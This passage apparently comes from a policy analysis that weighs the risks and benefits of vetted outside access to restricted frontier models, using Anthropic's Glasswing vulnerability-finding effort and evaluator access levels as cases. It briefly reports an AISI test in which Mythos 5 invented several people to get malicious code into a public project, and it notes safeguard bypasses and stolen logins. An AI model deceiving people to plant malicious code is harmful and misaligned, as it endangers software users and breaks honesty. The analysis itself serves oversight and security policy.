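| Evaluators leak weaknesses in the safeguards | Secure reading rooms, access logs, confidentiality agreements | People remember what they read |
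| Evaluators carry secrets to a rival | Separation of duties, confidentiality agreements | Experts are scarce, and some work for several developers |
| Evaluators use an unguarded model in an attack | Minimum necessary access, accounts that expire | A real attack can look like a test |

Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. The RUSI taskforce's ratings are harder to reconcile with this, because AL2 includes fine-tuning. The taskforce counts fine-tuning as changing the model's internals, and it rates that type of access high for four of the eight risks.

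Part of the disagreement disappears if evaluators fine-tune a separate copy in an isolated environment, as the taskforce recommends, because their changes then can't affect other users. Evaluators could still train the copy to be better at attacks, but an evaluator with a helpful-only model can already misuse it at AL1, so moving to AL2 adds less risk than the ratings suggest. However, Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, before Mythos Preview showed how well models could write exploits, and misuse of an unguarded model would probably do more damage now.

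White-box access is further off. As of January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could let evaluators test a model without seeing its weights and without revealing the tests to the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

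Giving evaluators more time appears to be a lower-risk improvement. At the misuse and leak rates in the original worked example, giving a team of 20 four weeks with a model instead of one would add about 0.00002 successes, or one for every 43,000 such evaluations. Even if the true rates were ten times higher, the added risk would be small compared with the chance of missing a dangerous ability before millions of people can use the model. This applies only to evaluators who use a model on the developer's servers, because a team that holds the weights could permanently lose control of them on the first day.

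## Does vetted access prevent enough harm to justify the risk it adds?

Refusing an applicant adds no misuse, but it may leave a bank with a flaw that thieves later use, or let a model reach the public with a dangerous ability that an outside tester would have caught. In the worked example, giving 200 organizations access added $4.5 million of expected harm in six months, so access is worth the risk only if those organizations prevent more harm than that.

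The benefits of vetted access tend to outlast its risks, because flaws usually stay fixed once someone fixes them, while much of the added risk fades within months as public models catch up.

### What Glasswing's defenders found

By late May 2026, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity.

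Later figures are much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's October count of at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Only some partners answered the survey behind these figures, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

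Outsiders can't check most of this. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own software quietly, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project.

According to Epoch AI (2026), notable organizations published around 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Some of the rise may come from OpenAI's similar effort or from more people looking for flaws.

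These counts don't show how much the restricted model added, because defenders would have found some of the flaws with public models. The closest comparison comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the public model Opus 4.6. But Mozilla may have put more effort into one search than the other, and public models have improved a lot since then.

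### Why so few flaws have fixes

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The table shows the status of those findings as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
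| Fixed | 629 |

Only about one in eight reported flaws has a fix. The share was similar in May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow, but it has also sent many more reports, and some maintainers received theirs only a few weeks ago.

The bottleneck is people, who have to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report, and then design and test a fix. In October Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Many maintainers are volunteers, and a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, so a volunteer who received 20 of them and fixed one at a time would need about 40 weeks. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

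Organizations fix flaws much faster in code they own. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A bank that scans its own payment software is therefore likely to fix the flaws it finds faster than the rate in the open-source figures.

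The quality of the findings is also in dispute. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious. They confirmed about 91% as real but only 62% as serious. The software company Echo warns in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* that the remaining findings may be worse, because the reviewed ones were unlikely to be a random sample.

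Anthropic was short of reviewers, so it began sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, went through 34 of these reports in November. He rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to decide on the other nine. When more than half the reports are wrong, sending them unreviewed shifts much of the work from Anthropic to the maintainers.

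VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher about the project as a whole. The security company found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in between. Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure of 629, but both figures are small next to 37,966. The ledger may run behind because it shows a flaw's details only after the disclosure period ends.

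### Why an unfixed flaw is dangerous

Once a flaw has been found and written up, the finder, a reviewing firm and a maintainer may all hold the description. An attacker who steals it doesn't have to find the flaw independently. A Microsoft partner leaked a similar description in 2012, and Anthropic's list of suspected flaws would be far more useful to an attacker than the details of a single flaw.

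By convention, researchers disclose a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch is available if that comes sooner. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to shorten the period to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but an overloaded volunteer maintainer may miss it, and attackers could then read about an unfixed flaw.

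A patch protects only the people who install it. It also shows attackers where the flaw was, and current models can turn that information into an exploit within hours.

Defenders still have reason to look for flaws, because the flaws exist whether or not defenders find them, and other people may be finding the same ones. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among the ledger's 7,349 entries and warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If other defenders can find these flaws, attackers probably can too, which makes fixing them more urgent but also suggests that nobody needed Mythos to find them.

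### From flaws found to attacks prevented

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found it, written a working exploit and used it against someone. Most flaws are never used in an attack. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the low count could also mean that many of the fixes arrived in time.

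As a rough illustration with invented odds, suppose each of Glasswing's 129,000 flaws had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that cost $1 million. Fixing all of them would prevent about 13 attacks and $12.9 million of harm, nearly three times the added harm in the worked example. If partners fixed only one flaw in eight, as open-source maintainers have, they would prevent $1.6 million of harm, which is less than access would add.

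The calculation also counts every fix as a benefit of the restricted model. Epoch AI couldn't say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws in practice. If the improvement was small, defenders could have got much of the benefit from public models, and the case for vetted access would be considerably weaker.

A few benefits are easier to count. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email. That one transfer is equal to a third of the $4.5 million, though a public model might also have detected the fraud.

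### What outside testers have caught

Testers prevent harm by finding problems with the model itself. In 2025, for example, CAISI, the US testing body, studied ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand the system and later attack the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI reported that the attack worked about half the time and that the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

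A more recent example is AISI's test in July 2026, when Mythos 5 invented several people to get malicious code into a public project. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic called the model's behaviour in that test severe. This is weaker evidence that outsiders catch what developers miss, because Anthropic was finding similar incidents in its own records at about the same time. Still, AISI noticed much sooner than Anthropic had.

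Outside testers miss things too. Government agencies reportedly approved Fable 5 shortly before its release, and Amazon's researchers still bypassed its safeguards. This supports giving several teams access, since they are likely to try different approaches.

Testers can't find much if safeguards block their work. In the summer of 2026, a researcher commenting on the LessWrong post *Model access for third-parties* wrote that cyber safeguards had become a huge obstacle to research on controlling AI systems. Another wrote that Apollo Research had no access to Fable without its strict filters on AI research. METR, by contrast, had publicly said that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions.

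The commenters also disagreed about whether evaluators should complain in public. Some feared that openness about special access would bring developers many more requests and make them less willing to grant it. But if evaluators don't say what they couldn't test, outsiders may mistake a limited test for a thorough one.

### Misuse inside the company

When a company keeps a model in-house, its leaders and staff can still use it, and may do so with fewer safeguards than any customer. They could use it to break into a competitor's systems or influence politicians. If the model were much stronger than anything outside the company, they might gain a lead that nobody could challenge. Outsiders would struggle to notice because they wouldn't know what the model could do, and they would have weaker tools to defend themselves.

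This argument casts doubt on a step in the marginal-risk calculation. When a bank applied for access, the risk of misuse by the developer's own staff cancelled out because it seemed to be the same whether or not the bank had access. But if outsiders with access can discourage or detect misuse inside the company, giving them access lowers that risk, and the reduction counts as harm prevented.

According to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, a company could probably include outsiders without raising the risk much if there were only a fifth as many of them as employees with access. If outsiders and employees are equally likely to misuse the model, the outsiders add 20% to the expected misuse. Including them therefore lowers total expected misuse if it reduces employee misuse by more than a fifth.

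Whether vetted access prevents enough harm to justify its risk depends on what the outside organizations can see. An evaluator embedded at the developer might notice an executive using the model against a competitor. A bank that only sends queries to the model would learn nothing about such misuse, but it could at least repair its own systems before anyone attacked them.

The argument is mostly about models stronger than today's. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with forecasts of how much AI will speed up software research. In June 2028, the best internal models would make researchers 2.8 times as productive, and models three months older would make them about twice as productive. By February 2029, the figures would be 84 and 9. A three-month delay would then make outsiders about nine times less productive, compared with 1.4 times in June 2028. The post says these numbers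 probably overstate the gap for the kinds of work outsiders do.

### Three proposals for wider or fairer access

*Model access for third-parties* argues for "model access parity", meaning that outside safety researchers, auditors and others working on the effects of AI should be able to use nearly the same models as a developer's own staff. The post is mainly about letting outsiders use the models for their own research, and it pays less attention to access for AI companies' trailing competitors and the general public. It names five things that could widen the gap between staff and outsiders: models that are never released, delays before release, safeguards, high prices, and tools such as fine-tuning that only employees have.

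Another forum post, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, would turn Glasswing into a regular stage before release:

1. The main developers and the government agree on a standard group of organizations that get early access to each new model, for perhaps two or three months.
2. Each organization regularly publishes its view on whether the model is safe to release. These reports are only advisory at first, but they build up a record of whose judgement is good.
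3. Later, governments could add formal approval, for example by requiring a large majority of the group to agree to a release.

This would also make defenders public evaluators, which Glasswing's members are not. The proposal covers only ordinary misuse, and its author presents it as a first step that sceptics of larger AI risks could accept.

"Responsible Advanced Access" comes from four employees of the cable company Comcast: Vaibhav Garg, Elizabeth Chernow, Jayati Dev and Noopur Davis. Aspen Digital published the paper, which does not necessarily reflect the Aspen Institute's view. The four compare today's access decisions with the early years of cybersecurity, when researchers and software makers had no agreed way to handle newly found flaws. They see three dangers in letting AI developers decide privately who gets access. No developer knows all the technology that critical industries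 use, so some would go unprotected. Companies left out would suspect favouritism and might lose customers to those let in. And developers might release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them.

Their remedy is public rules that set who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order organizations get access, who coordinates the process, and who defines and enforces the terms. They want eligibility to depend on risk, such as how much damage an organization's failure would do, and they think existing US bodies could run the process without a new licensing system. Comcast runs communications networks, so it would probably do well under these criteria. The criteria could still be right, though a small hospital might prefer different ones.

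### The case against wider access

Each new organization adds people who could misuse the model and logins that someone could steal. Vetting may also admit attackers and exclude defenders. A commenter on *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* argued that any realistic test of trustworthiness will favour established organizations and the people they vouch for. Governments and their contractors, which routinely break into computers, would pass, but many of their targets would not. Skilled attackers are also motivated to get through the checks, while busy defenders may give up on the paperwork. The commenter thought any safety benefit would come mostly from fewer people using the model, and a developer could reduce use further by withdrawing it.

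The proposal's author replied that nobody learns anything from withdrawing a model, and that a few dozen organizations are far easier to watch than the whole public. The author also cited security clearances as proof that societies can judge trustworthiness. The commenter answered, rightly it seems, that clearances involve detailed investigation of each person, much more than most access programmes do.

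Selected partners also gain an advantage over everyone else. Axios reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. The Glasswing Standard treats a few months' lead as modest and suggests rotating the groups that get it. But models now improve so quickly that a few months is a large part of a model's useful life.

People on both sides worry about concentrated power, but they compare vetted access with different alternatives. Vetted access spreads power more widely than keeping a model inside one company but less widely than releasing it to everyone, and most of the organizations that get access are already powerful.

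Developers can also deliver some of the benefits without giving access. In August Anthropic argued that risk is much lower when users receive only a specific result, such as a patch or an alert, and cannot steer the model. Its open-source work has already provided reports to 680 projects without their maintainers needing to use Mythos. Claude Security similarly gives customers a list of flaws with suggested fixes.

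A dishonest employee could still misuse such a list, perhaps by scanning a widely used library that the company relies on. But they would have to write the exploit without Mythos, whose lead was greatest at that step. Sharing results therefore keeps much of the defensive benefit and removes a large part of the risk. It works less well for penetration testing, which requires actual attacks, and it doesn't work for auditors, who need to see how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it.

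### A safety auditor with query access

Suppose a team of 20 auditors can query a version of the model without safeguards for four weeks. At the rates in the worked example, this adds about 0.00003 successful misuses, or $3,000 of expected harm. If the audit has even a 1 in 100 chance of preventing $1 million of harm, it prevents $10,000 of expected harm, and a serious flaw in a model with millions of users could easily cause more than $1 million of harm. The developer should therefore normally grant this kind of access.

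A high leak rate could change the answer. People reportedly got into Mythos Preview with the login of a contractor that evaluates models, so testers may be less secure than banks. If testers leaked ten times as often as the example assumes, the added harm would rise to about $17,000, more than the audit's assumed benefit. The developer could then require better security or let the auditors work on its machines.

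The audit is also worth little if the developer can ignore the results and the auditors can't publish them. The $3,000 figure assumes an average harm of $100 million per success, which is far too low for a biological attack, so an auditor testing for biological risks needs much stricter vetting, even for a short project with query access.

### An infrastructure firm with a reduced-safeguard cyber model

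A power company that gives 25 people access for six months adds about $22,500 of expected harm at the same rates. Access breaks even if the model lowers the chance of a $100 million attack on the company by about 1 in 4,400. That seems achievable for a company that many attackers would like to break into, so the developer should probably grant access, provided that the company can fix the flaws it finds.

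That condition may be hard to meet. Industrial equipment often runs for years without updates, and the company may have to wait for the manufacturer to supply a fix. If the company can't install fixes or isolate the vulnerable machines, access mainly produces a list of ways to attack the grid. The developer might then do more good by giving the manufacturer access instead.

How much access the company needs also matters, because Anthropic's tiers differ widely. In a test of Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks, reported by The Hacker News, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with Defense Access, and none for users with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. On that test, a dishonest employee with Red Team Access would get as much help as from a model without safeguards. A company that only wants to check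 suspected flaws should therefore start with Defense Access, or with a product that returns findings.

A power company might not need its own access if a specialist can do the work. In October Anthropic brought 11 firms into a programme for people who defend industrial control systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). If a few specialists served many power companies, there would be fewer logins to protect, but a breach at one specialist could expose all its clients.

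### An agency that wants the weights

Government agencies can benefit a great deal from these models. Testing with Mythos uncovered flaws in secret US government systems and software (Fadilpašić, 2026). An agency can't easily send the code of such systems to a company's ordinary servers, so it may ask for a copy of the model's weights.

The risk is much larger, because a leaked copy can spread without limit. Suppose the agency has the same 1% chance of a leak in six months as any other organization, but the leak reaches 10,000 outsiders instead of 50. The expected number of extra successes from leaks is then 0.02, the same as for all 200 organizations in the worked example combined. An agency would have to be 200 times less likely to leak than the other organizations for its risk to match that of a hosted login. The developer also couldn't see or stop what the agency did with the model.

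The developer should therefore usually refuse to hand over the weights and instead offer to run the model for the agency on an isolated, classified network. The agency would get most of the defensive benefit, and the developer's staff could keep some control over the copy. An agency that rejected the offer would have to explain what it could do only with the weights. It might answer that it needs the model on a system with no outside connection, where company employees are not allowed to work.

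A few facts could reverse the decision to refuse. If an open-weight model can already do the same things, a leak of the restricted one adds little, but then the agency could use the open model instead. A US agency might hesitate to do so because the strongest open models are Chinese. If the agency has exceptionally good security and vital systems that no hosted model can reach, the benefit might outweigh the risk. But if the agency's own hacking and surveillance count as harm, the developer may want to refuse even if the weights never leak.
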